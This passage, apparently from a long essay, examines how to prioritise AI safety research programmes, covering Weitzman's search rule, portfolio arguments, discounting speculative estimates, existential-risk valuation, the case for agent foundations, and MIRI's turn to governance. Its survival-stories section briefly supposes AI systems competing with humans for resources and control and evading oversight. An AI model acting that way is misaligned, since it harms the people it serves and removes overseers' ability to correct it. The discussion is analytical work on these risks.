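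Weitzman's solution is to give each box a reservation value, z. This is the size of prize that, if Pandora already held it, would leave her indifferent between stopping and opening the box. Suppose the box costs c and contains a prize v with probability p, and otherwise nothing. If she already holds z, opening the box improves her position by v − z with probability p. She is indifferent when that expected improvement equals the cost:

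p × (v − z) = c, so z = v − c/p

She should open the box with the highest reservation value first and stop once she holds a prize larger than the reservation value of every remaining box.

| Project | Chance of success | Prize | Cost | Expected gain if tried alone | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer project | 50% | 10 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Long shot | 10% | 40 | 1 | 3 | 30 |

A funder who can afford only one of these projects should choose the safer one, but if she can try both, she should start with the riskier one. She pays 1 for a 10% chance of winning 40, and if that project fails, she moves on to the safer one, which is worth 4. Her expected total is −1 + (0.1 × 40) + (0.9 × 4), or 6.6.

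If she starts with the safer project, she should try the long shot whatever happens, because even a prize of 10 is below the long shot's reservation value of 30. Her expected total is then 6.5. She ends up with the same prizes in either order, but starting with the long shot gives her a 10% chance of avoiding the cost of the safer project, which saves 0.1 on average. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar example in terms of information, since the result of the riskier box can change what the searcher does next.

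Starting with the riskier project can be slightly better even when the safer one looks better in every respect. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop a process called alpha, which will save it either 100 or 55, or one called omega, which has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop and has a higher expected saving. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 to the company and omega 19.7. Yet the best plan is to develop omega first, which has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

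The rule also limits how small the chance of success can be. In the invented example, the long shot should come first if its chance of success is above about 3.1%. Between 2.5% and 3.1%, it is worth trying only if the safer project fails. Below 2.5%, it is not worth trying at all.

These limits depend on the long shot having a larger prize. If two projects would produce the same result, Weitzman shows that the searcher should prefer the one with the higher chance of success per dollar. This is a serious restriction for research on existential risk. Suppose two AI safety programmes would each solve the whole alignment problem if they worked. The one with worse odds then gets no special treatment, and its advocates need to explain what its success would achieve that the other's would not.

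Weitzman also assumes that only the best result is used. This fits a company choosing between two ways to make the same product, or a laboratory choosing between two designs for a safe AI, but not a choice between research on vaccines and research on preventing nuclear war, since the world can benefit from both. If the benefits of the two hypothetical projects could be added together, the funder should do both, and would expect to gain 7 whichever came first.

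Weitzman also lists cases his model leaves out, including projects that run at the same time, projects whose results bear on each other's chances, and projects that can be abandoned halfway. He thought the rule might still be a rough guide in these cases. Time limits are a bigger problem for programmes that aim at survival. If a catastrophe may arrive before a second project can finish, the funder is close to being able to open only one box, and should give more weight to the safer project.

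### Spreading researchers across assumptions

Funders can also support several programmes at once. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that AI safety researchers should pursue a range of approaches because nobody knows what advanced AI will be like. Some researchers expect future systems to resemble present ones, so they find experiments on present systems useful. Others expect large differences and work from first principles. Researchers also disagree about whether to specify human values directly or have a system learn them from data, and about whether future systems will be unified agents or collections of separate modules. If teams work under different assumptions, it is more likely that at least some of them will be right.

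On this view, a programme is worthwhile if it explores a reasonable assumption that others neglect. Krakovna gave the example of MIRI, whose work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Krakovna also wanted more people to study modular AI systems and less popular learning algorithms, and mentioned the idea of awarding funding by lottery among proposals that had passed a quality test.

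The benefit of spreading support across research programmes depends on how their assumptions are related. Suppose two programmes each have a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 30% if they succeed in exactly the same circumstances, 51% if their successes are independent, and 60% if they rely on contradictory assumptions and so can't both succeed. A third programme that repeats an assumption the others already cover may add very little, however good it is.

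Krakovna does not say how large each programme's share should be. An assumption counts as covered whether one researcher works on it or a thousand. A funder could set the shares by moving researchers from one programme to another until an additional researcher would add the same value in both. The result depends on how quickly returns diminish, as it does for programmes A and B, which have 210 researchers between them.

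| Progress grows in proportion to | Value of A's next researcher, relative to B's, with 10 in A and 200 in B | Best division of the 210 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The logarithm of n | 4 | 35 in A, 175 in B |
| The square root of n | 0.9 | 8 in A, 202 in B |
| n itself | 0.2 | None in A, 210 in B |

If returns are logarithmic, each programme's share of the researchers should be proportional to its chance of mattering, so A should have a sixth of them and is badly understaffed. If returns follow the square-root pattern, A already has slightly too many researchers. If returns do not diminish at all, a funder has no reason to support A unless it wants to avoid relying on a single bet. People can therefore agree with Krakovna that a portfolio is needed and still disagree about whether MIRI, or any other unusual group, should have more money.

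The portfolio argument also makes this a question for a group rather than for each researcher alone. 80,000 Hours recommends that a large, coordinated group work out the best way to divide its people among problems and the direction in which the current division should shift, then consider who is best suited to each problem. A mathematician who could do excellent work in one area but only average work in another may be right to join the first, even if a typical researcher would do more good in the second.

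### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

If a large enough benefit can justify work with any chance of mattering, however small, it becomes hard to refuse anything. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands ten dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but the stranger can always name a larger number. If your disbelief doesn't grow to match, the expected harm eventually outweighs the loss of ten dollars.

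Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that he had met many people who thought charities working against human extinction must be the best ones. They reasoned that the human race is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

One reply is that choosing between A and B doesn't require such an argument. Both programmes have the same enormous potential benefit, so its size doesn't affect the comparison, and chances of 10% or even 2.5% are common in business and medicine. This reply works for a funder who has already decided to spend the money on existential risk. It doesn't help someone choosing between A and malaria nets, because the chance that one researcher in A will make the difference is far smaller than the chance that A matters. 80,000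 Hours estimates that one more person working on a problem with a very high score reduces existential risk by one part in 100,000, and on a problem with a somewhat lower score by one part in ten million, although it warns against relying on these figures.

Acting on a tiny chance can be sensible. People reasonably wear seat belts even though a seat belt is very unlikely to save the driver's life on a particular journey. However, there are good statistics on how well seat belts work, but none on how often a theory of ideal reasoning prevents an AI catastrophe.

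Karnofsky's objection concerns this difference in evidence. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate addressed this problem by, in effect, giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. With the same adjustment, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

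Estimates of how much good a project will do can be adjusted in a similar way. The prior is what one would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best combined figure is an average of the two, each weighted by one divided by its variance:

adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

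Suppose projects have an average value of 0, with a variance of 1, and somebody estimates the value of a new research programme at 100, with an error variance of 99. The estimate is unbiased, but its error is so large that adjusting it towards the average reduces it to 1.

The same formula can resolve the mugging. Suppose the stranger claims that paying has a value of X, and that the typical error in this claim is also about X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). This is about 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.01 when X is 100, so a more extravagant claim deserves less attention. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common habit of discounting a doubtful estimate by some round figure. Someone who assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless seems cautious, but still values it at 0.0001 × X, which is enormous if X is large enough.

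The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments beneath the post that rough estimates should shrink towards a prior, and said that his own organisation did this informally. But he argued that the right prior is not always normal, or even log-normal (where the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve), and that neither fits the mugging.

The choice of prior matters a great deal because a normal prior makes a project ten standard deviations better than average practically impossible, while a log-normal prior implies that some projects are hundreds of times better than a typical one. Suppose, under the log-normal prior, that a typical project has a value of 1 and that the spread of projects and the error in an estimate are each a factor of ten. An estimate of 100 then shrinks to about 10, and one of 10,000 to about 100. Large claims still lose most of their value, but larger ones no longer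 count for less than smaller ones.

Nobody knows which prior to use for research on existential risk, because hardly any finished programme has a known effect on survival. Karnofsky admitted that one usually can't put reasonable numbers on the prior or the error, and preferred to state an intuition openly and let others challenge it. Relying on intuition leaves room for prejudice against unfamiliar work, but some adjustment is hard to avoid, and it can easily reverse a close comparison. If a sceptic of programme A starts from a prior of 1% and gives the advocates' estimate of 10% less than a sixth of the weight, the result is below 2.5%, and adding a researcher to B is worth more than adding one to A.

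Advocates can respond by improving the evidence. If nine independent estimates were all 100, each with an error variance of 99, their average would have an error variance of 11, which would raise the adjusted value in the first example from 1 to about 8. Nine people repeating the same argument would not have this effect, because they would share the same errors.

### How much is survival worth?

The smallest acceptable chance also depends on the size of the prize. In Weitzman's two-outcome case, a project is worth trying only if its chance of success, p, is greater than its cost divided by the prize, c ÷ v. If the prize is a thousand times smaller than people thought, the minimum chance is a thousand times higher.

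The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that reducing existential risk is often worth much less than people say. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) begins with a calculation by Nick Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, the future holds about 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

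Thorstad objects that this treats a risk spread over ten million centuries as if a single action could remove it. Humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long. Many people who worry about existential risk put the risk at 15% to 20% for this century alone. A tiny reduction in total risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, most of it in centuries that people today can hardly influence.

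Thorstad's second criticism is that these calculations ignore background risk, the risk of other catastrophes. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries after escaping a catastrophe in this one. At 1% a century, it can expect 99. Thorstad applied this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on reducing the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. The original estimate, on the most favourable of three models, was that each year of life saved would cost between 13 cents and $5. When he counted only the effect on this century's risk and set the background risk at 20%, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. With a background risk of 1%, the biological programme costs between $13 and $50 per year of life, which is still less than the charities.

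Thorstad's other criticism is that calculations like Bostrom's assume the Earth will stay heavily populated, even though birth rates are falling in most of the world. He cites one projection in which only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs.

None of this changes how A and B compare if both would reduce the same risk in the same century, because a smaller prize lowers the value of both in proportion. It affects whether either is worth its cost, and it affects long shots first. In the example with the safer project and the long shot, cutting both prizes to a quarter of their size still leaves the safer project with a small gain, while the long shot only breaks even.

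Thorstad's figures depend on what happens to the risk after this century. He acknowledges that reducing risk now could still be enormously valuable if what he calls the time of perils hypothesis is true. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, so surviving this century could secure an extremely long future. People who think catastrophe is likely need this hypothesis most, because if the risk stays high, preventing any one catastrophe is less valuable.

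*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) rejects Thorstad's conclusion and defends the argument from the possibility of a vast future. That argument can be defended even if the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, because a 1% chance that humanity will last ten million centuries adds 100,000 centuries to the expected future, far more than Thorstad's four. But nearly all of that value comes from one unlikely possibility, and a funder who shrinks speculative estimates as Karnofsky does would use a lower figure than 100,000.

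## What would show that a programme is essential?

A long shot is one of several ways to improve humanity's odds. Some defenders of agent foundations have made the stronger claim that nobody will align smarter-than-human AI without it. If they are right, and if survival depends on alignment, then P(S|not R), the chance of survival if the programme fails, is very low. To establish this, they have to show that everything else people might try would fail. Showing that the research is good, or even that it would help, is not enough.

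Rice and Manheim tried to find out what the defenders were claiming. They read papers and forum discussions, consulted researchers on several sides, and sorted what they found into four arguments. Issa Rice had begun this work two years earlier in a forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), which drew replies from several of the people it discussed. The post concerns the strong position that agent foundations matters far more than any other technical work on alignment, and that humanity is almost certainly in deep trouble if it neglects that work.

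### Four arguments for agent foundations

The incidental utility argument is the weakest. It holds that the research has some value because it improves people's understanding of topics that matter for AI safety, so it supports only the claim that the research is worthwhile. Wei Dai, for instance, has argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure could fail. But the research may not even be worthwhile if it speeds up AI more than it helps alignment, a worry Dai gave as a reason for no longer working on decision theory.

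The other three arguments all treat the research as necessary for alignment, but they differ in what it has to produce.

Deconfusion is MIRI's word for research that makes a muddled concept clear enough to reason about. People were once deeply confused about infinity, electromagnetism and where animals came from, but learned to think about them coherently. The deconfusion argument is that researchers can do the same for minds and agents, that this will help developers predict, avoid and fix safety problems, and that there is no hope of aligning advanced AI without it. Becoming much less confused may be enough, even without a finished theory. Nate Soares expected the research to help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure, including some that nobody had thought of.

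This explains why MIRI studied problems that seemed remote from real AI systems. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote in 2018 that it studied decision theory because unsolved puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination revealed "holes or anomalies" in the best available understanding of good reasoning. The aim was not to make AI systems follow a decision theory. Bensinger argued that a developer who doesn't know what good reasoning is will struggle to tell in advance which designs are promising or to find the root cause of a fault.

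The precise specification argument requires more than clarity, because the goal is a theory of rational agency so exact that people could build an advanced AI from the ground up and know how it reasons. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, expected people to be able to do this at some point, but he did not necessarily claim to be working towards it.

The prediction argument requires a theory that can roughly predict what any AI system will do, however its developers built it. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. But John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied to Rice's post that he was mainly working towards this kind of theory.

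Precise specification and prediction are special cases of deconfusion, since anyone who had either theory would be much less confused about agents. A more ambitious theory would do more good, but it is harder to show that humanity can't survive without it. An advocate who claims that survival requires a theory of every possible AI would have to show that understanding one AI very well would not be enough. It is easier to believe that survival requires some kind of deconfusion. But as Richard Ngo has pointed out, research on the safety of machine learning also makes people less confused about minds, and cognitive psychology might too. Deconfusion could therefore be essential even if MIRI's way of pursuing it is not.

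### How far a theory can reach

Critics have often asked whether a theory of ideal reasoning could help developers understand the AI systems they actually build. To address this, Rice and Manheim distinguish precise theories, which still work two or more levels away from where they start, from imprecise ones, which work at most one level away.

Some of these are levels of abstraction, where people ignore details to simplify a problem. Economists would have a precise theory if they could start with what individual people want, work up to trade and markets, and then to inflation and recessions. Other levels are levels of indirection, the steps between a theory and the thing it is supposed to help with. For agent foundations, the steps run from the theory to machine learning, and then to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks.

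At every step, the theory may leave out something important. Suppose its conclusions have a 70% chance of remaining correct at each step. They then have a 49% chance of being correct after two steps and a 24% chance after four. If the chance at each step is 99%, the chance after four is 96%.

David Manheim objected to the definition in a comment on Rice's post. Even an exact model loses accuracy at each level above the one it describes, so adding levels never helps. In Manheim's view, the advantage of a precise theory is that people can work out how much accuracy they are losing. Economists keep using the false assumption that people are rational partly because they can begin to estimate how wrong it is. (Manheim then joined Rice in writing the paper, which keeps the original definition.)

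Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has used the idea of levels to argue against agent foundations. He expects MIRI's theories will always be relatively imprecise, and so won't extend to the AI systems that people build. He makes an exception for deconfusion that concerns AI directly. For example, he thinks it was important to correct the assumption, once held by many people, that they could simply unplug a dangerous AI. That idea was only one level away from real systems, whereas most work on agent foundations seemed to him further away.

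Paul Christiano, who has developed a rival approach to alignment, doubts that there is a precise theory to find, because the details of good reasoning may be "messy". Ngo called the opposite view "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, says he described it as a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can calculate an object's momentum from its mass and velocity, but biologists have no comparably simple formula for fitness, which depends on the animal and where it lives. The page adds that people also disagree about what the dispute is about.

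Demski replied that the research doesn't depend on realism. He did not believe there was "a true rationality out there in the world", but he was still confused about agents, and he thought AI safety work looked "fairly hopeless while still so radically confused". Bensinger similarly expected that doing the mathematics would improve people's informal descriptions of reasoning, and would probably show that they had been using some of the wrong concepts.

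Ngo largely agreed with that goal and was enthusiastic about finding imprecise theories of intelligence. But he doubted that precise technical research was the way to find them, and wanted agent foundations to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. This is a disagreement about priority, and if Ngo is right, humanity may need the understanding that MIRI was looking for without needing MIRI's programme. Ngo also admitted that a couple of his past criticisms had missed what the researchers cared about, partly because nobody had set out their position clearly enough to criticise.

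### Some agent or every agent

The difference between precise specification and prediction, which Demski first pointed out, is a difference in logic. Let K(x) mean that people can understand and predict, to their satisfaction, how an advanced AI system x will act. The two arguments then need theories that make different statements true:

precise specification: there is some x for which K(x)

prediction: K(x) for every x

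The first is much easier to achieve. But if ten companies are building advanced AI and only one adopts the design that people understand, the theory gives no assurance that the other nine companies' systems are safe. An advocate of precise specification therefore also has to argue that the other companies will copy the safe design, that governments will make them, or that the first safe system will somehow protect everyone from the rest. The theory must also be ready before somebody builds AGI by another method.

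Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical approaches to alignment, ranked the possible results of theoretical work by the strength of the guarantee each would give. The best result would be a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm, with a proof or very good evidence that the algorithm satisfies the definition. The next best would be a proof about an impractical algorithm, plus reasons to think a practical one is equally well aligned. Computer scientists already have something like this for Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from rewards. They can prove that the basic version eventually finds the best policy, but the version that works on hard problems uses neural networks and had no known proof when Kosoy wrote. The weakest result on Kosoy's list is a rigorous model of every way alignment could fail, with informal reasons to think that a particular algorithm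 avoids them all.

Kosoy thought a sane civilisation would wait for the best of these, but that people in the real world should use whichever is ready when rival projects become too dangerous to ignore. This is a good reason to do theoretical work, but it also weakens the claim that a complete theory is essential, because humanity wouldn't need the strongest result if it could survive with the weakest.

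Kosoy also considered prediction too ambitious. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science (named after a different Rice), rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given interesting behaviour, so researchers would have to put some limits on the AI's design. Wentworth, however, means the kind of prediction that statistical mechanics makes possible. Physicists could in principle calculate how a gas behaves from quantum mechanics alone, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest. A theory like that could be very useful without covering every possible program. Bensinger didn't think people could have such a theory during the critical period when AGI is new.

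Wentworth believed the case for a predictive theory was "both sufficient and true" as a reason to put this research first. He said it wasn't necessary, because the research could deserve top priority even if nobody ever produced such a theory.

### The premise that carries the necessity

Rice and Manheim combine the three stronger arguments into one logical formula. With letters for its parts, it is:

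agent foundations is promising = A and M and (I or (F and H) or G)

- A: AI safety matters.
- M: research on the safety of machine learning is not promising.
- I: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI.
- F: people can find a precise theory of rationality.
- H: people can use that precise theory to help align AGI.
- G: people can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of arbitrary agents.

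Inside the brackets, I is the deconfusion argument, F and H together are the precise specification argument, and G is the prediction argument. The formula leaves out incidental utility because that argument has a different conclusion. Rice gives an earlier version without A in a post, and works out that a critic must reject either M or all three arguments in the brackets. Rejecting precise specification means denying either F or H.

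G has no counterpart like H. But a theory that predicts arbitrary agents could come too late or be too hard to apply. Rice and Manheim mention elsewhere in their paper that a critic could say even this theory would not be enough. The formula needs another term to cover these possibilities.

The claims inside the brackets are about whether people can find a theory and whether it would help. If they are all true, success would improve humanity's chances, which is the worthwhile claim. Only M bears on what happens if the programme fails.

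M is too weak to show that agent foundations is essential, because it concerns only one group of rival approaches, and an unpromising rival may still succeed. If machine learning safety has a 20% chance of working, and would secure survival if it did, humanity has at least a 20% chance of surviving without agent foundations. Showing that agent foundations is essential would require the stronger claim that no other approach, or combination of approaches, will align AI in time.

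Defenders could try to show that a programme is essential by refuting the alternatives one by one. According to Rice's post, they think that iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal to align AI by repeatedly breaking hard tasks into easier ones, doesn't break the thinking into small enough pieces. Even if that is right, it rules out only one approach. Suppose there are ten others, and an advocate shows that each has only a 5% chance of success. If their chances are independent, there is still a 40% chance that at least one works.

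A better strategy is to find an obstacle that all the alternatives share, so that their failures are not independent. If all ten alternatives would fail for lack of the same knowledge, the chance that any of them works could be close to 5%. MIRI argued along these lines in January 2024, when it described most alignment research as either unrelated to the core difficulties or based on assumptions that made those difficulties disappear.

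### Reaching the Moon without calculus

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of a shared obstacle, as Rice and Manheim summarise it, compares aligning AI without a better understanding of agency to trying to send a rocket to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus, let alone Newtonian physics.

In Yudkowsky's version, a group of mathematicians in an imaginary world studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. An aircraft enthusiast objects that nobody plans to fire a rocket from a cannon. The mathematicians know this, but they study the cannonball because anyone who knew how to reach the Moon could easily solve this simpler problem, and at present nobody can. Better fins or engines won't help, because nobody knows what path the rocket should follow. If alignment is like this, one gap in knowledge would cause many different designs to fail, which is the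 kind of reason needed to claim that a programme is essential.

The analogy shows what such a gap would look like, but it can't show that AI alignment has one. Readers know that orbits matter to Moon landings because they have heard of Newton. The imaginary mathematicians don't have that knowledge, and they admit that it is hard to know in advance which questions will matter. Decision theory might be as necessary to alignment as the cannonball problem is to Moon landings, or it might not be needed at all.

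Engineers have also built many things before anyone had a good theory of them. People had used steam engines for about a century before Sadi Carnot began to explain what limited their efficiency. Bensinger accepted that somebody who didn't understand probability theory might, with enough trial and error, build a machine that reasons about probabilities, since evolution produced humans that way. But he objected that the machine's designers would be "flying blind".

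The case for needing a theory of agency before building powerful AI depends on the premise that developers won't get a second attempt. When early steam boilers exploded, people built better ones, but they could not recover from an AI that had killed everyone. Many people who prefer other kinds of safety research accept this premise but doubt that theory is the only way to get the first attempt right. Shah, for example, expected that developers would first build powerful systems that were not far beyond human ability, and that they could make these safe by working on machine learning directly. The systems could then help researchers with the deeper theory before anyone built something much more powerful. If so, humanity might eventually need a theory of agency without having to finish it before developers build the first powerful systems.

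### Other ways to survive

Even if nobody can align AI without agent foundations, humanity might survive without aligned AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, sort the ways this could happen. They begin with a simple argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In any future where humanity survives, one of those two premises is false. They find four main ways that it could be:

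1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does want to destroy humanity.

The philosophers think all four face serious problems. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, and millions of systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous even if nobody builds a superintelligence. (Rapid progress since they wrote has made a technical plateau less plausible.) A ban would require rivals to stop racing. AI systems would have reasons to compete with people for resources and control. Oversight depends on fallible people and switches, so small risks would add up over thousands of years. Whenever a system proved safe, developers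 would also be tempted to build a stronger one.

These are good reasons to worry, but they don't prove that each story is impossible. Cappelen and colleagues want optimists about AI to say which story they rely on. Someone who calls agent foundations essential has a harder task, because they must show that nearly every story without it will fail.

Several of the stories make little use of a theory of agency. The philosophers suggest that a serious AI accident might persuade governments to agree on a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended passenger airship travel. Even the alignment story requires only an AI with no reason to destroy people, not one with excellent values. The philosophers imagine an AI that cares only about obscure mathematics, or one that takes over the world and leaves humans to live in something like a wildlife refuge. People might also make conflict less likely by giving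 AI systems rights and treating them as partners.

The philosophers estimate the chance of doom by treating the stories as four layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, so they multiply the layers' chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. They illustrate this with five imaginary people who have different opinions. The last column of the table adds a test of the claim that agent foundations is essential, by setting each person's chance for alignment to zero, as if the programme's failure made alignment impossible.

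| Imaginary person | Chance of each story, in the order above | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if alignment is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 94% | 88% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 78% | 57% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 52% | 40% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 34% | 27% |

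None of these people could call agent foundations essential. Even the pessimist, who gives every story a one-in-ten chance, gives humanity a better than one-in-four chance of surviving without alignment. To lower that chance to 5%, the pessimist would have to give each of the other three stories only about a 1.7% chance.

A defender of agent foundations could reply that people who don't understand agency may also be unable to oversee a powerful AI, so the programme's failure would remove two layers. The pessimist's chance of survival would then be 19%, all of it from the two plateaus. It falls to 5% only if each plateau has a chance of about 2.5%. So the claim that the programme is essential depends on a forecast that neither scientific obstacles nor people's own decisions will prevent extremely powerful AI from being built. Nothing in decision theory or logic supports that forecast, and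 an expert on agent foundations is in no better position to make it than anyone else who follows AI and politics.

Whether alignment research is essential also depends on the period considered. If the question is whether humanity survives this century, a ban that lasts until 2100 is enough. The philosophers consider a few thousand years, and a ban would have to last that whole time. Someone who thinks governments could maintain a ban until 2100 but not for thousands of years might reasonably call alignment research essential in the long run and still expect humanity to survive this century without it.

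### Working back from the missing research

A reader of *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* thought the post required the defenders to prove too much. Its arguments all start from agent foundations and work forwards to an aligned AI, as if this research had to solve alignment alone. The reader proposed working backwards from the smallest amount of research that mainstream AI developers would still need to align AGI, beyond what they will have completed by the time they create it. We could then ask which of the questions that people can start on today are most likely to belong to that missing research.

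The reader would then favour questions whose answers would help with other parts of the missing research and were less likely to hasten AGI. They would also favour questions that few other researchers are studying. On this reasoning, agent foundations could be an overwhelming priority even if it never produced a theory that anyone could use to build an AI.

This is a better argument for priority than the ones in the formula, because it accounts for other research and for what an extra person would add to it. But it doesn't show that the programme is essential. Solving either two theoretical problems or five engineering problems might supply the missing research. The reader's test would pick the theoretical problems because there are fewer of them, but humanity could survive by solving the engineering problems instead.

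Even if a question belongs to the missing research, it may not be a good one to work on, because the value of solving one necessary problem depends heavily on progress on the others. Suppose that AI will be safe only if researchers solve ten separate problems in time, and that each has an independent 50% chance of being solved. The chance of solving all ten is about 0.1%, and guaranteeing a solution to one would raise it only to about 0.2%. If the other nine had already been solved, the same work would raise the chance from 50% to 100%.

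### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI's leaders came to doubt that alignment research would be finished in time. In 2020, Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. By January 2024, MIRI considered it very unlikely that the whole field of alignment could make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a late 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

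Meanwhile, politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes how the institute lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time but became relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. In the philosophers' terms, MIRI had moved its main effort from alignment to a cultural plateau, although it wants the halt to last only until the world finds a realistic way forward.

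At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) claimed that the halt itself was essential. Without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research, it wrote, "an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely". In the January update, MIRI had said that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but it prioritised them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to do so.

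The institute continued to support some alignment work, and the EA Forum's topic page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team. But Soares and Yudkowsky no longer think people with today's mental abilities should attempt technical alignment at all. They would rather find ways to enhance human intelligence and let the smarter people who result work out how to align AI. On this view, somebody must solve alignment, but the present generation's research on it is not the way to survive.

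In a footnote to MIRI's January update, a colleague named Lisa disagreed with the institute's new priorities. She argued that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, including theoretical frameworks that drew on MIRI's experience with agent foundations.

The claim that only a halt can save humanity has to pass the same test as the earlier claim about agent foundations. MIRI must show that alignment, oversight and a technical plateau together offer very little hope. Its main evidence against alignment is how little progress the field has made, including at MIRI. One reader of the update found this unconvincing. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, and said many of them shared the same assumptions. The reader compared them to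 physicists in the late nineteenth century, who spent decades looking for the ether because nearly all of them assumed that absolute rest existed. The reader thought people could still solve alignment within ten years, and wanted more of them to try from different starting points.

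## How can a programme be defended without claiming that it is essential?

Many people who work on agent foundations have never claimed that humanity's survival depends on it. Some say only that it would help with AI safety. Others say that it is fascinating, or that basic science has often proved useful in ways nobody foresaw. These claims are much easier to defend, but a student or funder who accepts them may still wonder why anyone should choose this research over something else.

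### Wei Dai's four purposes

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, devised one of the decision theories that MIRI built on. In a post from the summer of 2019, he explained why decision theory still interested him even though he doubted that people would solve it definitively. MIRI recommended the post in its *August 2019 Newsletter* (2019). Dai listed four purposes for the research.

One reason to study decision theory is to learn about the nature of rationality and of philosophy itself. Trying to solve decision theory might show whether good reasoning has a simple theory, whether philosophers can make real progress on such a problem, and how they do it. Dai cares about this because he expects people to need superintelligent AI to do philosophy for them, and thinks philosophy will otherwise fall disastrously far behind other kinds of progress. To build an AI that does philosophy well, people may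 first have to understand what doing it well involves, a subject Dai calls metaphilosophy. Decision theory could therefore contribute to human survival, but only indirectly.

Another purpose is to understand how flaws in an AI's decision-making could cause it to fail. For example, if an AI gives in to every threat it believes, anyone who knows this has a reason to threaten it. A developer who has studied such cases is more likely to look for the fault before releasing the system. Rice and Manheim chose this purpose as their example of incidental utility, and it leads more directly to safer AI than the other three.

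Dai also wanted to make progress on puzzles that seem important in themselves, such as free will, coordination between agents, and what people can infer from the fact that they exist. One of the puzzles is whether to be "updateless", which means sticking to the policy you would have chosen in advance. Suppose a stranger who is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. On heads, he pays you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 on tails. The coin lands tails and he asks for the $100. Paying gains you nothing now, but before the toss, being someone who pays was worth $4,950 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays, though philosophers disagree about whether it should.

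The last purpose is to put human rationality on firmer foundations so that people reason better. This could help anyone who makes decisions about AI, although other training, such as a good statistics course, could also help them.

Dai also said the research was not meant to find the correct decision theory for developers to program into an AI, or to help anyone argue that an AI's decision-making has no flaws. He thought any theory people came up with might have a weakness that other agents could exploit, and that even a formal definition of such a weakness might be faulty. He preferred to work on how an AI could find and fix its own mistakes. Similarly, someone who has to factor a huge number is better off looking for an algorithm than starting to divide.

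A reader asked why anyone should trust an AI to remove flaws that people cannot check for. Dai guessed that an AI that starts with a roughly sound way of doing philosophy might correct its remaining errors, while one that starts with a roughly correct decision theory might not. These disclaimers make Dai's defence more honest, but Dai can then no longer cite the two uses that a newcomer would probably think of first.

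### The question Dai left open

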